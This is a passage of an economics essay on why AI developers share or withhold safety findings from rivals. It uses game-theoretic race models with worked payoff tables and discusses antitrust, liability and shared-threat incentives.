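The first row of the table most closely matches a finding about a training method. Whether the method works matters to every developer, much as the level of demand matters to both firms. Developers also order chips and build data centres well in advance, which is more like choosing a quantity than a price. If the comparison holds, they should keep such findings secret.

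A finding that a developer's own model needs expensive safeguards is more like news about its own costs. The third row suggests that the developer does better by sharing such news, but only if it commits to sharing in advance. In that example, a firm that learns its cost is 6 makes 20.25 if it keeps quiet and 16 if it tells its rival, so it would want to back out of the agreement.

The resemblance is weak in both cases. In these models, a rival uses the information to decide how much to produce or what to charge, but never to make a better product, which is the use Anthropic said it was trying to avoid. The models also leave out harm to the public and the possibility that coming first is worth far more than coming second. Developers compete on both price and capacity, and the prediction reverses depending on which one the model assumes. Still, the models show that a firm can have good reason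 to keep a secret from a competitor that would understand it perfectly and pay for it.

### Knowing where a rival stands

Models of technology races address a different danger, that knowing a rival's position may change how careful a developer is. In a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described in 2013, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

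A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When there are only two teams and each knows the other's skill, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the trailing team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.05 ahead runs a 95% risk.

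If each team knows only its own skill, *c*, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*), again up to a maximum of 1. If neither knows even its own skill, both choose μ/(2*e*), where skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. These rules give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity, *e* | Highest possible skill, μ | Neither team knows any skill level | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
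| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman emphasised that information increases the danger, and complete ignorance is safest in every row. But developers already test their own models, so the last two columns are more relevant to whether they should share the results with each other. Learning about the rival makes no difference in the first row, lowers the risk in the second and raises it in the third.

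Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later studied races in which the better-performing team is more likely to win but not certain to. They called a race more decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their model, teams that discover they are far apart have less reason to cut corners, but teams that discover they are close compete harder. They found that public information is generally safer than private information unless the race is very decisive.

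By this reasoning, sharing a capability finding is safest when it shows that one developer is well ahead, and most dangerous when it shows that two are nearly level. These models treat each team's skill as fixed, so they cover only the effect of knowing a rival's position. If a finding also helps the trailing developer improve, sharing it could turn a safe gap into a close race.

Shevlane and colleagues warned that work on evaluations could itself cause harm, for example by advancing dangerous capabilities and helping them spread. No public evidence shows that the exchanges of 2025 and 2026 did this, but they tested the warning only weakly. OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's released models, mainly to see how they behaved, so neither company learned how to build a dangerous capability. When they announced the weaknesses in internet cryptography, they withheld the methods. The loss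 records are a better test, because every developer can use them to see how fast two leading companies are improving. But OpenAI published the first only on 22 November 2026, and rivals could hardly have trained a new model in response by early December.

### A sale that fails although it would do good

The earlier example of a developer choosing safeguards shows how a competitor's loss can stop a useful sale. Safeguards cost 10, the model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model without safeguards causes harm of 100. As before, the buyer bears 30 of that harm and the public bears 70.

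The buyer then guards the model only if it has the finding, which it would pay up to 4 to get. The finding also reduces the public's expected loss by 0.2 × 70 = 14.

Now add a cost to the seller of 5 for informing the buyer, because the buyer becomes a stronger competitor.

| | Gain if the finding changes hands, before any payment |
|---|---|
| Buyer | 4 |
| Public | 14 |
| Seller | −5 |
| Total | 13 |

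The buyer will pay at most 4 and the seller wants at least 5, so they make no deal, even though a sale would produce a total gain of 13 for everyone combined. Both companies are rational and agree on every number. If some of the seller's 5 became extra profit for the buyer, the total gain would be larger and the buyer would pay more. The example assumes that the buyer's competitive gain is too small to matter, perhaps because competition passes most of the benefit on to customers.

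A government could make the sale happen by paying a little over 1 towards the price. That is much less than the public's gain of 14, but the government would need to know that the finding existed, and companies might start to demand payment for findings they would have shared anyway.

The seller could also remove the parts that help a competitor most. Suppose a version without any training details is worth 3 to the buyer and costs the seller only 1. The two companies could then agree on a price of 2. Anthropic did something similar with METR's assessment, where the conclusions were published without much of the evidence. Withholding evidence brings back the problem of judging information, because the buyer has less reason to trust the conclusions.

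### Antitrust, liability and confidentiality

The law can add to the seller's cost or reduce what the buyer will pay. Antitrust law is a worry when competitors talk to each other. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in a 1978 case about the gypsum industry that exchanging price information is not automatically illegal, so courts look at its effects. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines are stricter about some exchanges. If competitors tell each other what they intend to charge or produce, the Commission may not need to prove an effect on the market.

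A test result on an unreleased model can indicate what the company will sell and roughly when, even though it usually contains no prices. Two developers that know this about each other could find it easier to delay their products together. An agreement to hold back a dangerous model would probably carry more antitrust risk than the exchange of findings that led to it, even if both companies wanted to protect the public. They could lower the risk by sending findings through a third party and letting only safety staff see them.

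Liability can raise or lower the value of a report to its buyer. A developer that buys a report, learns that its planned model is dangerous and releases it without safeguards gives anyone the model harms a strong case in court, so it may prefer not to know. If owning the report added 1.5 to the buyer's expected legal costs, the report would be worth 2.5 to it instead of 4. A report that leaves some doubt is particularly awkward, because the developer may decide against safeguards for good reasons and still look reckless later.

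Extra liability for having known about a danger discourages the sale, but a law that makes developers pay for more of the harm they cause encourages it by giving them more reason to want findings. If the buyer bore 40 of the harm in the example, it would pay up to 6, and the sale could go ahead at a price between 5 and 6.

The seller also takes legal risks. If it tells a rival in writing that its own model is dangerous, the document could become evidence against it. A buyer that relied on the result might sue if it turned out to be wrong.

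The developer may not be free to sell everything in the report, either. A finding can include an evaluator's private test questions or details of a customer's network, which contracts may forbid the developer to share. Governments may also want to influence what is disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely about what to disclose of their work on cryptography, and a private sale to a third developer would have undermined the purpose of that consultation.

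The Frontier Model Forum argues that legal ambiguity about what companies can share discourages sharing, and calls for clearer frameworks and protections. One model is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits when they shared information about cyber threats and defences. A description of an attacker's methods fits that law fairly well, but a result showing that an unreleased model can guide a novice through laboratory work does not.

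Kolt and colleagues propose a different incentive, a rule of reciprocity under which only developers that contribute information about risks would receive any. This rule may appeal least to the leading developer, which has the most to reveal and perhaps the least to learn.

Legal protection can reduce only the legal costs of informing a competitor. If the seller in the example faced legal costs of 2 on top of its competitive loss of 5, a new law could remove the 2, but the seller would still lose 5 and the buyer would still offer no more than 4.

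### When a shared threat makes rivals share

Rivals have good reason to help each other if an accident at one company would hurt them all. A serious attack that used one developer's model might lead governments to restrict every developer, or frighten away customers across the industry.

Suppose the seller would bear 30 of the 70 that falls on others in the example, through stricter rules and lost customers. If it keeps the finding to itself, it expects to lose 0.2 × 30 = 6 from an accident at its rival. Sharing the finding prevents that loss at a competitive cost of 5, so the seller is better off giving the finding away than keeping it. This holds whenever the seller's share of the harm exceeds 25.

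Developers give each other jailbreaks for free, plausibly because the finder loses little by sharing one, while the shared harm it could cause can be as large as with other findings. Describing a jailbreak reveals little about how its finder trains models, but an attacker who uses it against several companies could embarrass the whole industry.

Other industries show that safety information is easier to share when it doesn't help competitors. The Frontier Model Forum points to aviation and nuclear energy as sources of lessons. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect plants and spread lessons from mistakes, partly because another accident could have threatened them all. But most of those companies served separate regions and rarely competed for customers. Airlines do compete, but a report on a near-collision doesn't help a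 rival sell more tickets. AI developers face a harder choice when sharing a result would both warn a rival and help it catch up.

Developers nevertheless sometimes publish information they treat as sensitive. Anthropic gives computing power as an example of a commercially sensitive subject, but it has published figures on how it allocates computing power, as well as measurements of how much of its research AI does and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic wants developers to slow down together, and it may think others will agree only if they can see what is happening inside the leading companies. For a company with that aim, informing competitors is part of the benefit of publishing.

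### What the cost of informing a rival predicts

If this loss is the main obstacle to sharing, we would expect developers to be most open about safeguard flaws and attackers, less open about what their models can do, and most secretive about why their models can do it. They would become more willing to talk after a model's release, because customers and competitors can then see much of its ability. They would also tell governments and evaluators more than they tell each other, provided they trust those recipients to keep secrets. Developers' publicly known behaviour fits these predictions, although their private exchanges might not.

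If this explanation is right, developers will also be more open with companies that do not compete with them. A developer might tell a hospital or a bank about a dangerous cyber capability months before it told another developer, even if the other developer offered more money. If the main difficulty were judging the information, other developers should be the easiest customers, since they have the most experience testing for such capabilities.

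Common tests would help distinguish the two explanations. If developers mainly struggle to judge each other's findings, common tests should increase trade. But if they mainly fear helping a competitor, common tests could make them more secretive, because a rival could interpret and use each result more easily.
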